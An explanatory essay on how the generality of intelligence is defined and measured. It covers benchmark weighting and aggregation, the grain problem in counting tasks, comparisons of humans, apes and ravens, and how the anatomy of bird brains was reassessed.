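# Defining and measuring the generality of intelligence: breadth of competence and its human-centred limits

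## What it means for an intelligence to be general

General intelligence, in everyday use, is the ability to cope with all sorts of situations, including ones that nothing in an agent's past prepared it for. ("Agent" here means anything that acts towards goals, such as a person, a crow or a computer program.) Psychologists use the phrase for a statistical factor behind people's scores on mental tests, biologists use it when they compare species, and AI researchers use it for a kind of machine that many of them are trying to build. All three groups need a way to tell whether one mind is more general than another, and they mostly do this by setting tasks and recording who succeeds.

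Examiners can test an agent on only a few of the endless tasks they could set. Because they are human, they tend to pick tasks that humans, or other mammals, find natural. A high score can therefore mean that the agent is broadly competent, or only that it is good at the things its examiners are good at. Telling these two possibilities apart is the main difficulty in measuring generality.

In May 1997 Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Commentators said it was not really intelligent because it only searched blindly through millions of move sequences. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) agreed with their conclusion but not their reasoning. He argued that neurons work blindly too, and that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent. He thought Deep Blue fell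 short because it was too narrow. It could win a game of chess but could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game afterwards. He concluded that it was a "little bit" intelligent.

Discussions of general intelligence usually contrast humans with more specialised animals. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares compare humans with the peregrine falcon, which dives through the air at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface of the sea. Neither animal could survive in the other's environment. Humans have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales in machines they designed, although their distant ancestors seldom faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026)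 makes the same point using habitats, since a species from the African savannah now lives in deserts, tundra and tropical forests, and on oceanic islands.

Comparing a falcon with humans in a submarine is a little unfair to the falcon, which has no industry to draw on. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) argues that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, including tools, language and other agents, and never to the agent alone, much as the power to light a bulb belongs to a battery, wire and socket together. On that view, an industrial society out-dived the whale, and a single human without tools would have done as badly as the falcon. The example is still informative, because no society of falcons has built a submarine. But it is evidence of what a species with thousands of years of accumulated culture can do, and much weaker evidence of what a single human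 brain can do.

### Range, difficulty and learning

Someone who calls one mind more general than another may mean that it can do more kinds of task, that it can do harder ones, or that it learns new ones more readily. These need separate names. Generality, strictly, is how widely an agent's competence extends across different tasks. Capability is how hard the tasks are that the agent can do. Readiness to learn is about what an agent could learn to do with some experience, regardless of what it can do now.

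Deep Blue was highly capable at chess but had almost no generality. The reverse is at least conceivable. The online reference entry *general intelligence* describes a mind weaker than a human's that could still learn across a very wide range. It would lack humans' evolved specializations for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other, but would have whatever makes humans versatile. No such mind is known. If one is possible, "general" and "human-level" are different properties that need separate tests.

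The range of tasks a system can do is also different from its readiness to learn new ones, though people often confuse the two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality from 0 to 5 and give AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, a 1 because it only plays Go. Yudkowsky and Soares count AlphaGo as a clear step up from Deep Blue, because a variant of the same algorithm went on to break records in chess and to play Atari video games well. The two assessments don't conflict on the facts, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are grading a finished program by what it can do, while Yudkowsky and Soares, who advise asking how much something learns rather than how much it knows, are grading the method behind it.

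Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list eight notions of generality used in machine learning alone, including variety of tasks, goals, or input data, success on tasks absent from training, and performance that humans find surprising. They add that most papers don't define generality, even when their central argument depends on it.

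### Competence as a proxy

People look at what an agent has done mainly to predict how it will do at other tasks. Barack and Jaegle describe this in terms of dispositions, which are properties that appear only under the right conditions, as fragility does when a glass falls. Calling a student good at maths means that the student could solve some problems they have never seen, and the problems they have already solved are evidence for that.

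An examiner can only infer this disposition, so *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes a system's performance on a test from the hidden capability that makes some systems perform better than others. Competence across many tasks is therefore a proxy for that capability. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) explains why the capability matters in practice. Scores on set tasks give an evaluator little basis for predicting performance on unforeseen ones, whereas in humans a trait such as cognitive ability helps predict later school grades.

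Proxies for generality can overrate a narrow system or underrate a general one. A machine made of a thousand separate programs, with a switch to choose between them, could pass an exam of a thousand tasks, but there would be no reason to expect it to manage another. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects on these grounds to defining general intelligence as a list of abilities, since a bundle of narrow skills is not obviously general intelligence and the list is never complete. Yudkowsky and Soares give an everyday example. Alice has just moved to a new town and memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies the map. A test on those three trips would not favour Beth and might favour Alice, who has less planning to do, even though Alice would get lost going anywhere else.

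Conversely, an agent may have the capacity but fail the test because it lacks hands, electricity, or any interest in the reward. *Just aware enough* (2026) takes up a definition by Harding and Sharadin that tries to allow for this: a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The definition depends heavily on which conditions count as appropriate. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) gives the example of a server running a language model in a desert with no power source, where failure is no evidence about the model's intelligence, but most real cases are harder to judge.

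*General intelligence* argues that a single capacity may lie behind success at many different things. Its example is captaining a ship and working a forge, which would look like unrelated trades to an ancient Greek. Someone who knows about brains might notice that both involve breaking a long plan into nested steps and correcting movements as they go wrong. A creature that improved at this shared work would get better at both trades. The entry calls this example hugely oversimplified. Its real evidence is that humans outdo chimpanzees at a great many things, including things like proving theorems, for which evolution cannot have prepared them one by one. This is decent evidence that these abilities have something in common, but it doesn't show whether they share one capacity or a dozen.

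Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think the hidden capacity is a distraction and that generality is breadth of performance, a system's expected score over some distribution of tasks. They imagine three engineers designing robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports and gets a robot that plays all three. The second chooses handball and badminton in advance and gets a robot that fails at polo. The third assumes that a single "athletic intelligence" underlies every sport, and finds that no single setting of it can meet the three sports' incompatible demands.

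The story shows that an engineer can aim at breadth without a theory of what produces it, but not that an examiner can do without one. The successful engineer knew that polo was on the list. An examiner who can test only a sample of tasks has to infer how a system would do on the rest, and needs some reason to think that performance on the tested tasks is related to performance on the untested ones. Dhar and colleagues offer a mathematical guarantee that tightens by a factor of roughly √n when a system covers n tasks instead of one, but it applies to new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones, and someone still has to specify that distribution.

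### Three choices behind any measure

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual kind of score like this:

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Here π is the agent, M is the set of tasks, and R(π, μ) is how well the agent does on task μ. The 𝔼 stands for the expected result, since an agent's results can vary. The weight p(μ) sets how much each task counts, and the weights add up to 1. Anyone who builds a measure has to choose the tasks M, the weights p, and how to combine the results. The formula takes a weighted average, but one could equally take the agent's lowest score, which Hernández-Orallo calls worst-case performance.

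For example, suppose agent A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on three tasks, and agent B scores 0.6 on each.

| | Plain average | Average with the third task counting double | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A wins on the plain average, but B wins if the third task counts more than 1.2 times as much as each of the others. B also wins by far if the agents are ranked by their lowest score, though neither agent has changed. The choice of tasks matters just as much, since A leads by 0.9 to 0.6 without the third task. The choices of tasks and weights are not independent either. If an examiner counts the third task as two tasks, and the agents score the same on both halves, the effect is the same as doubling its weight, which puts B ahead. Even the plain average therefore depends on how the examiner divides and counts the tasks.

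R also requires further choices. Hernández-Orallo points out that if scores on one task run from 0 to 1 and scores on another run from 0 to 10,000, the second will outweigh the first unless someone rescales them. He also notes that research teams often choose the problems on which they test their own methods, which can make an apparent average closer to a best case. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) also calls for a stated resource budget, including limits on time, memory and number of attempts. In his view, a claim of generality that omits the tasks, their distribution, the performance measure or the budget is undefined rather than false.

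The method used to combine scores has changed the verdict on a real system. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took ten published scores for GPT-5, a language model from 2025, covering abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and memory. Their plain average is 58%. Their geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, is 16%. Their harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive to low scores, is 0. The last two figures are so low because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. The 16% also depends on a convention. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth. If he had used a hundredth, the geometric mean would have been roughly 40%.

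The rule for combining scores does not always matter much. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how AI models handle long texts, ranked 26 models by arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means and got almost the same order each time. Ranking by the lowest score changed the order slightly more. Presumably the models had similar profiles, with the strong ones strong nearly everywhere. The rule matters more when agents have different strengths, as is normal when comparing a crow with a child or a person with a program.

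Even so, AI testing uses the plain average by default. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) finds it in several of the best-known collections of language tests, and works out how a developer could reach the top of such a ranking with the least effort. The developer trains on whichever tests offer the largest gains and stops once the total is high enough, so weaknesses that are hard to fix can remain.

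Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any single number for general intelligence is arbitrary. If one model rates a system at 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that rates it very differently. They are right about the number, but some comparisons between agents are not arbitrary. If one agent does better than another on every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also grant that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible standard. The arbitrariness is a problem in less clear-cut cases, where each agent can do things that the other cannot.

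### Who chooses the tasks

Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that general intelligence is real and think a great deal depends on it, but they admit that there is no "mature formal theory" of generality. They say that a mind is more general if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, but they cannot say how to quantify the environments or the challenges in them. Formal measures exist, including one that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which Yudkowsky and Soares cite in a note. Each of these measures has to choose some way to quantify environments and challenges.

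Whether an AI system counts as generally intelligent can depend on who chooses the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that AI systems already have general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, and three other families did not. Under definitions based on economic effects, the claim could not be judged without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Because investors and regulators act on such verdicts, he wants to know who wrote each definition and what they stand to gain from it.

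Bias towards human abilities is harder to see when humans are compared with other species, because every examiner shares it. The top level of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is mastery of the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. That is a reasonable standard for people wondering which human jobs a machine might take over, but an odd one for minds in general, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes should not be the standard instead. An agent could learn to detect electric fields in water, talk to dolphins by echolocation and do many other things that no human can do, without getting any closer to the top of the scale.

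## Counting the tasks that animals face

The tasks that animals usually face offer a broader standard of generality than human tasks do. Every animal has to find food and shelter, stay alive and reproduce, so perhaps a mind is general if it copes with tasks like these. Some people limit the standard to mammals, whose problems are closer to our own. At least one writer who did so offered it only as an intuition, because they lacked a principled measure, and compared it to the idea of intelligence people had when they thought birds were stupid. The argument for including all animals is more developed, and it leads to the surprising conclusion that a beetle has a highly general mind.

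### Intelligence and generality as separate axes

That argument comes from a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Its author uses "intelligence" to mean how well a mind performs, which is close to capability as defined earlier, and thinks people confuse this with how wide a domain the mind deals with. AlphaGo plays Go superbly but does nothing else. Insects are not clever, but their domain is the whole physical world, where they have to move around, feed, escape predators and find mates. Humans perform well across a wide domain.

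A program can become more intelligent without becoming more general. An earlier version of AlphaGo presumably played worse than the final one, but both played only Go. The author thinks humans differ from chimpanzees in much the same way, because chimpanzees live in the same physical world and deal with the same broad kinds of problem, only less cleverly. The author later wrote that, by the same reasoning, someone with a PhD is no more general than a child. Evolution would explain why most animals are so general. For hundreds of millions of years they have had to survive against competitors in varied and changing surroundings, where the author expects narrow specialists would quickly have lost out.

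Most people would not call a beetle very intelligent, and many hesitate over a Go program. The post credits another forum user, Matthew Barnett, with an explanation, which is that the everyday word refers to the product of the two quantities:

$$\text{everyday intelligence} = \text{generality} \times \text{intelligence in the narrow sense}$$

Suppose generality is the share of 100 tasks that an agent can do at all, and narrow intelligence is its average score, from 0 to 1, on the tasks it can do. For a beetle that manages 90 tasks with an average of 0.1, the product of the two is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A Go program that manages one task with a score of 0.9 gets 0.009, and a human who manages 90 tasks with an average of 0.8 gets 0.72. These results fit ordinary usage fairly well. But each product is the agent's average over all 100 tasks, so it depends on the list just as much as any other average.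 If the examiner struck out 85 of the beetle's 90 tasks, leaving 15 on the list, the Go program would score 0.06 and the beetle 0.03.

One commenter doubted that an agent could be very general and hardly intelligent at all. The commenter argued that a chicken does many things badly and most things worse than chance. Random turns would eventually solve a Rubik's Cube, whereas a chicken would mostly leave it alone. The commenter has a point, since an agent that fails at everything has no range, and the post's author agreed that the two axes are probably not perfectly independent. But the cube is weak evidence about chickens, because they have no fingers and encounter nothing like it in their lives. Whether the failure counts against a chicken's generality depends on whether the cube belongs on the list of tasks.

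### Bees, beavers and chimpanzees

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reach the opposite conclusion on insects. Bees are good at making hives and beavers at making dams, but neither learns to do what the other does, while people can learn both by watching. Bostrom and Yudkowsky therefore compare all non-human life to programs like Deep Blue, each competent in its own restricted domain. They leave open whether human intelligence is truly general, but are sure it applies far more widely than that of other animals.

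Yudkowsky draws the same contrast with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times the size of theirs, yet humans have mastered a huge variety of domains for which they have no instincts. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, another forum post, recalls how he used the comparison in a dispute with the AI researcher François Chollet to suggest how an AI smarter than us might relate to us. Humans control the future of chimpanzees, not the other way round. This difference is striking even without a list of tasks, but it is a difference in power, which a species could gain by being more general or just by being cleverer.

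Neither side disputes what chimpanzees can do. The two sides are counting different tasks, as a pair of short lists shows:

| Tasks | Chimpanzee | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Find food, find shelter, avoid predators, find a mate, raise young | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Build a dam, keep bees, play chess, prove a theorem, reach the Moon | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Both lists together | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

On the first list chimpanzees are as general as humans, and on both together they are half as general. The LessWrong author could object that the second list is unfair, because proving a theorem is just a harder instance of solving a problem, which chimpanzees can do, so their failure shows lower intelligence and not a narrower range. Yudkowsky would call theorem-proving a new domain. Almost any gap between two minds can be described in either way, as a missing kind of task or as a familiar kind that has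 become too hard. Yudkowsky and Soares combine the two descriptions in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* when they write that humans can learn "more complicated and weirder stuff" than mice, which can learn their way through a maze, since "more complicated" suggests capability and "weirder" suggests breadth.

An experiment on children and apes suggests how much the choice of tasks matters. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. The other six were social, and included following someone's gaze and copying a solution an experimenter had demonstrated. On the physical tasks, the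 children and the chimpanzees got about 68% right and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes between 33% and 36%.

Judged only by the physical tasks, chimpanzees match small children. The children lead by about 15 points if all 16 tasks count equally, by about 20 if the physical and social halves count equally, and by nearly 40 on the social tasks alone. Although the two groups tied on the physical tasks overall, the children were better at following an object that an experimenter had moved out of sight, and the chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using the stick. Herrmann and colleagues also warn against reading much into the absolute percentages, because subjects could get some tasks right a third or half of the time by guessing but could not guess at others.

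They had set out to test whether humans simply have more general intelligence than apes. If so, they reasoned, the children should have been ahead by a similar margin on all the tasks, but they were not. They proposed instead that children have special skills for learning from other people, and that these skills later give them access to all of their culture's knowledge. The result counts against a uniform human advantage at the age of two and a half, but much less against Yudkowsky's claim, which is about what humans can go on to learn. It also suggests that tasks differ greatly in how much further learning they make possible. Learning from a demonstration was one of 16 tasks, and a child who is good at it may later learn thousands of others.

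### Which tasks belong on the list

Under the definition, a task counts if animals usually face it, but the definition includes no reason for using that criterion. Feeding and mating matter a great deal to animals, but that doesn't make them a fair sample of what minds can do. If they were, playing Go and doing physics would both have a weight of zero.

The definition does not make clear which tasks it covers. Bats find insects in the dark by echolocation, sperm whales hunt far below the surface and squirrels remember where they buried their nuts. If the list includes every task that some mammal faces, each mammal will fail most of it, and probably none will look very general. If it includes only the tasks that all mammals face, it shrinks to a few broad headings like feeding and raising young, and every species passes. "Usually" implies a cut-off somewhere in between, which whoever applies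 the definition has to choose.

Dhar and colleagues argue that an examiner can measure generality without a permanent list of tasks, by specifying a diverse and representative sample at the time of the test. This is sensible for testing a language model whose users' requests are on record, because the sample can represent those requests. No such record exists for minds in general. A sample of animal tasks may represent animal life well, but the examiner must still justify choosing animal life as the thing to represent.

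Researchers also use lists of tasks on animals they weren't designed for. Herrmann and colleagues based their list on a theory of primate life, in which apes need to understand space, quantity and causes to find food, and need social skills to cooperate and compete with others in their group. Other researchers have since used all or part of the list on ten more primate species, according to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, and have given the full list to four species of parrot. Because the list covers skills that matter to primates, the results can't show how primates and parrots would compare on skills that matter to parrots.

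### How many tasks is finding food?

Even if everyone agreed on the list, an examiner would still have to count the tasks, which have no natural unit. Bostrom and Yudkowsky remark that modern humans do "literally millions of things to feed themselves", from ploughing to driving to work. Feeding is one task for both a human and a bee if tasks are counted by goal, but counting by activity gives the human millions of tasks and the bee far fewer. Feeding alone could then account for the human's lead in generality.

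Philosophers of biology call this the grain problem. Atkinson and Wheeler (2003), in *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning*, take the name from Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths, who raised it against psychologists who explain each part of the mind as the solution to a problem our ancestors faced. Choosing a mate might be one such problem or several, since the animal has to find a partner of the opposite sex who is likely to be fertile and to make a good parent. Judging fertility divides again into judging youth and health. Sterelny and Griffiths see nothing that makes one level of description correct.

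Atkinson and Wheeler consider fixing the level at which problems are counted by looking inside the animal. If a single mechanism in the brain handles everything to do with mates, then choosing a mate is one problem, and otherwise it is several. They doubt that such neat mechanisms exist. As a way to measure generality, the method would mislead, because it would give the lowest count to the most versatile mind. An animal with fifty separate instincts would be counted as facing fifty tasks, while one that did the same fifty things with a single all-purpose ability would be counted as facing one. Atkinson and Wheeler think that psychologists can live with the grain problem by studying the mind at several levels at once, but this does not work for a score, which requires a single way of counting.

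Nor does the way of counting affect every agent equally. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example with three agents and three tasks, to which they then add a slight variant of task 3:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Variant of task 3 | Average of three | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 77 | 86 | 84 |
| Agent B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 | 85 |
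| Agent C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 88 |

Agent A ranks first when the list has three tasks but last when it has four, and agent C moves from last to first. If task 3 were finding food, the examiner could have reversed the ranking just by listing fruit and roots separately.

The same thing happens with a proposal to measure generality by counting. *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, a forum post, defines horizontal generality as the ability to contribute to many different tasks. When a reader asked for something more exact, its author imagined a long list of tasks and scored three agents on the first three: inventing a profitable AI system, building a skyscraper, and forming a cat that catches mice, mates and raises kittens. A cat contributes to one of these, a calculator to two and a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to all three, so by this count a calculator is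 more general than a cat. But if catching mice, mating and raising kittens are separate items, the list has five tasks, and the cat scores three to the calculator's two.

Part of the problem is that "contributing" requires so little that a calculator does it whenever an engineer uses one. The author therefore adds vertical generality, the share of a task's mental work that an agent can do without help. Cats and plants score well on this measure and calculators score badly, which seems right. But to calculate the share, the examiner has to divide the task into subtasks and count them.

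Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging, which uses a two-player game to set the weights. One player picks agents to get a high score, and an opponent picks tasks to get a low one. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy, and the opponent's mix of tasks becomes the weighting. For the scores in the table, the equilibrium puts about 70% of the weight on task 1, 30% on task 3 and none on task 2. Agents A and C tie at 85.06, just ahead of B at 85. Adding the variant as a fourth task doesn't change these scores, because the opponent has no reason to use it.

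This solves the problem of copies but discards information. A and C are 19 points apart on task 2, and the final result does not reflect this gap. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that such methods may judge agents on only a few of the available tasks. It adds that with a method that ignores copies, the examiner cannot give important tasks more weight. For example, an examiner who thinks finding food matters more than grooming could not make the score reflect that.

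*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) instead has similar tasks share their weight according to how similar they are. The examiner then has to supply a measure of distance between tasks. Finding fruit and finding roots are close together if the measure is based on the result, since both end in a meal, but further apart if it is based on whether the animal has to climb or dig. Deciding which measure to use requires already knowing how to count tasks.

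### What survival proves

Every species alive today has managed to feed, survive and reproduce, so all of them would pass a test made up of those tasks. Tapeworms would pass, and so would oak trees if plants were included. An AI system that does not eat or breed would fail, whatever else it could do. The cat in the three-item list scored its point in the same way, because one of the tasks was to be a cat.

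A test that every animal passes also misses differences that matter to researchers. Raihani, in *Can bees stop doing stuff, please?*, describes intelligence as behavioural flexibility, meaning that an animal drops an approach that isn't working, tries others and finds new ones. Evidence of this in insects was scarce until researchers gave bumblebees a version of the box-and-banana task, in which chimpanzees originally had to use a box to reach a banana hanging overhead. Raihani had felt safe leaving bees out of discussions of intelligence, but now wonders whether that was a mistake. If bees are flexible, the LessWrong post was wrong to use insects as its example of unintelligent generality. Either way, researchers already knew that bees survive, so survival could not have settled whether they are flexible.

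Defenders of the animal standard have a good reply to much of this. The problem of staying alive comes from the physical world rather than from an examiner, and an animal has to sense what is happening and respond in time, with a body that gets tired and hungry. Atkinson and Wheeler, setting out Sterelny and Griffiths' argument, explain that the problem also keeps changing because one animal's solution becomes another's problem. When cheats improve, those who catch them have to improve too. Few tests written by people are as varied or as hard to prepare for. AlphaGo would fail at once, because of a real limit on what it can do and not just because it differs from mammals.

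The reply shows that a measure of intelligence should include such tasks, because acting in a changing physical world is a serious test of a mind. It is less convincing as a case for using only such tasks, because what an animal has to cope with depends on where and how it lives. Koalas live almost entirely on eucalyptus leaves, and a tapeworm's food surrounds it. These specialists have survived, although the LessWrong author expected evolution to select against them. Herrmann and colleagues describe abilities that evolved to meet quite specific demands, such as some birds' exceptional memory for hidden food and pigeons' marked talent for navigation. Survival can also depend little on intelligence. An oyster releases millions of eggs, and a few survive without the oyster doing anything clever.

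Another difficulty, raised in the comments on *Horizontal vs vertical generality*, is deciding how much help an agent may have. Needing outside resources doesn't in itself mean that an agent can't look after itself. An AI system needs people to supply its electricity, but a cat doesn't make its own air or water either. One commenter suggested asking whether the agent could get by in an "uncaring" environment, one that gives it no special treatment. An AI system that earned money and bought its own electricity would pass. This test is fairer than asking whether the system eats, but much stricter than it sounds, since a human baby and most pets would fail it.

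Every species can find food where it lives, but a survival test can still rank animals if the examiner moves them out of the habitats that suit them. A koala would fail almost anywhere without eucalyptus, a rat would manage in a good many places, and a group of humans with tools would manage in more still. Such a test would measure breadth, and it would support Yudkowsky's view of humans over the view that all animals are about equally general. But the examiner would have to choose the habitats and decide whether ten kinds of desert count as one place or ten.

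## How birds came to be judged unintelligent, and why that changed

For much of the twentieth century, anatomists supported the belief that birds were stupid, because they thought the structure of a bird's brain showed that birds acted mostly on instinct. They were wrong about which parts a bird's brain has and which parts intelligence needs.

### Edinger's ladder

*Avian brains and a new understanding of vertebrate brain evolution* (Jarvis, Güntürkün and Bruce, 2005) traces the low opinion of birds to a theory that the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger (1855–1918) worked out between 1885 and 1908. Edinger was one of the first people to compare animals' brains using stains that made nerve cells visible. He and his contemporaries combined Darwin's theory with a ranking of living things that goes back to Aristotle. They pictured evolution as a ladder from fish through amphibians and reptiles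 to birds and mammals, then to primates and finally humans. They also thought living animals had kept their ancestors' brain structures, so each part of the human brain would have its origin in some animal lower down.

Most of the main parts of the brain looked alike in all vertebrates, but the inside of the cerebrum, the large front part, differed. A mammal's cerebrum has an outer mantle called the pallium. Most of the pallium is neocortex, a sheet of nerve cells in six layers, which is larger and more folded in humans than in small mammals. Underneath are the basal ganglia, where the cells form clusters. Edinger saw no layered sheet in birds. Nearly all of a bird's cerebrum consisted of clusters, in the same position as a mammal's basal ganglia, below the brain's fluid-filled cavity.

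He concluded that the cerebrum had built up like layers of rock, with each new group of animals adding a part on top of the old ones. In his view, birds had added an extra piece of basal ganglia that no other animal had, and only mammals had acquired a neocortex. He thought the old brain at the bottom controlled instinct and the new brain on top controlled learned and intelligent behaviour. Since birds seemed to have huge basal ganglia and very little pallium, he inferred that instinct controlled nearly everything they did.

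Too little was known about animal behaviour to correct him. Shimizu notes in *Why Can Birds Be So Smart* (2009) that early anatomists had mainly unreliable anecdotes to go on, and that their low estimate of birds' abilities seemed to confirm the anatomy. The names they chose then made the theory look like an observed fact. They called most parts of the bird cerebrum some kind of "striatum", after the striped look of the basal ganglia in mammals, although the parts in birds have no stripes.

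Some anatomists disagreed, but a 1936 textbook made the scheme standard. Harvey Karten and William Hodos, who helped disprove it, still used the old names in their 1967 atlas of the pigeon brain because they thought new ones would cause confusion. Researchers who worked on mammals continued to take those names literally and assume that birds could not think much. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) reports that when Irene Pepperberg proposed in the late 1970s to study whether parrots could use words as symbols, one reviewer asked what she had been smoking. Her parrot Alex learned to count and identify objects.

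### What the bird brain turned out to contain

From the 1960s, researchers could stain brains for particular chemicals and trace nerve fibres between regions. In mammals, the main part of the basal ganglia is rich in an enzyme called acetylcholinesterase and in nerve endings that release dopamine. In birds, only a small region near the base of the cerebrum has both. The regions above it, like the mammalian neocortex, receive signals for sight, hearing and touch from the thalamus, a relay station deeper in the brain. Some of them send signals down to the nerve cells that control movement. In the embryo, these upper regions switch on genes that mark the developing pallium in mammals.

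Twenty-eight neuroscientists met at Duke University in July 2002 to rename the parts of the bird brain. As the Avian Brain Nomenclature Consortium, they argued for the new names in a 2005 paper (Jarvis et al., 2005).

| Old name | What anatomists took it for | New name | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperstriatum | Basal ganglia unique to birds | Hyperpallium and mesopallium | Pallium |
| Neostriatum | Basal ganglia | Nidopallium | Pallium |
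| Archistriatum | A primitive amygdala | Arcopallium | Pallium |
| Palaeostriatum | Basal ganglia | Striatum and pallidum | Basal ganglia |

Anatomists now classify about 75% of a bird's cerebrum as pallium. Edinger also underrated the basal ganglia. They help both birds and mammals learn movements, so even a brain made almost entirely of them would not be limited to instinct.

He was right that birds have no six-layered neocortex, but this matters much less than he thought. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026) notes that the pallium is layered in both reptiles and mammals but consists of clusters in birds. If layers made animals intelligent, lizards should be more intelligent than crows. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* (2017) considers birds alongside the reeler mouse, a mutant whose cortex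 does not form normal layers. It argues that because some birds match mammals at using tools, handling numbers and anticipating the future, bird and mammal brains must carry out similar operations despite their different layouts.

Researchers have since found something like layers in birds. *Conscious birds* (2025) describes how a technique that maps the direction of nerve fibres revealed layers, columns and repeating circuits in the bird pallium, though only in the areas that process sensory information. These areas do not include the region that Rössler and Auersperg compare to the mammalian prefrontal cortex, which is essential for controlling and planning behaviour. Defending birds by saying that they had a proper cortex all along would be a mistake, because it would accept Edinger's assumption that they needed one. Researchers have also recently found some familiar circuits. Lu, Zhang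 and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, traced the connections between two visual regions of the pigeon pallium and found that they run both ways, but mostly forwards.

Anatomists still disagree about how the bird pallium evolved. Karten thought its clusters and the layers of the neocortex came from the same structure in a common ancestor. Luis Puelles compared embryos and concluded that much of the bird pallium develops from a different area than the neocortex, so the two must have evolved independently. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025) describes a decades-long dispute in which each camp kept to its own methods. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues the cell types in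 the chicken pallium. This and related work favours independent evolution. The University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals* reports that only a few types of excitatory neuron, the cells that carry signals through the pallium, have close genetic counterparts in mammals.

*Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) puts more emphasis on what the groups share. It describes cell populations that have stayed much the same even where the layout of the brain has changed completely, and it calls the conflict between models of brain evolution unresolved. Edinger's inference fails however that conflict is resolved. If birds and mammals inherited the same cells, those cells can evidently function without being stacked in six layers. If the two groups evolved their circuits separately,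 there are at least two ways to build a brain capable of flexible behaviour.

Brain size is also an unreliable guide to intelligence. The brains of parrots and songbirds (which include crows) hold about twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size, so a crow's small brain is weaker evidence of low intelligence than it seems.

### Ravens take a test for apes

The case for intelligent birds had to come from behaviour in the end, and some of it comes from the tasks on which Herrmann and colleagues had compared apes with small children. Researchers now call these the Primate Cognition Test Battery. (A test battery is a fixed collection of tests that every subject takes.)

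The physical tasks cover space, quantity and causality. In one, an experimenter hides food under one of three cups and swaps the cups around. In another, the experimenter shakes an empty cup, which makes no sound, and only lifts the other, so the subject has to infer that the food is in the lifted cup. The social tasks cover learning from a demonstration, communication, and "theory of mind", the understanding of what others see or intend. In one of these the experimenter struggles to open a cup, and the subject has to realise which cup the experimenter wants.

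In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted the battery for eight ravens they had raised by hand. Their version had 15 tasks and left out the one in which apes use a stick. The birds chose by pecking at a cup or pointing at it with their beaks. They took the tests at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old, although one bird stopped cooperating during the second round.

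The ravens did best on quantities and worst on space. They scored about as well at four months as at sixteen. They scored about the same as the apes in Herrmann's study on quantities and theory of mind, slightly lower on causality and communication, and clearly lower on space. Pika and colleagues caution that some of the labels overstate what the tests measure, since following someone's gaze is at most a first step towards a theory of mind.

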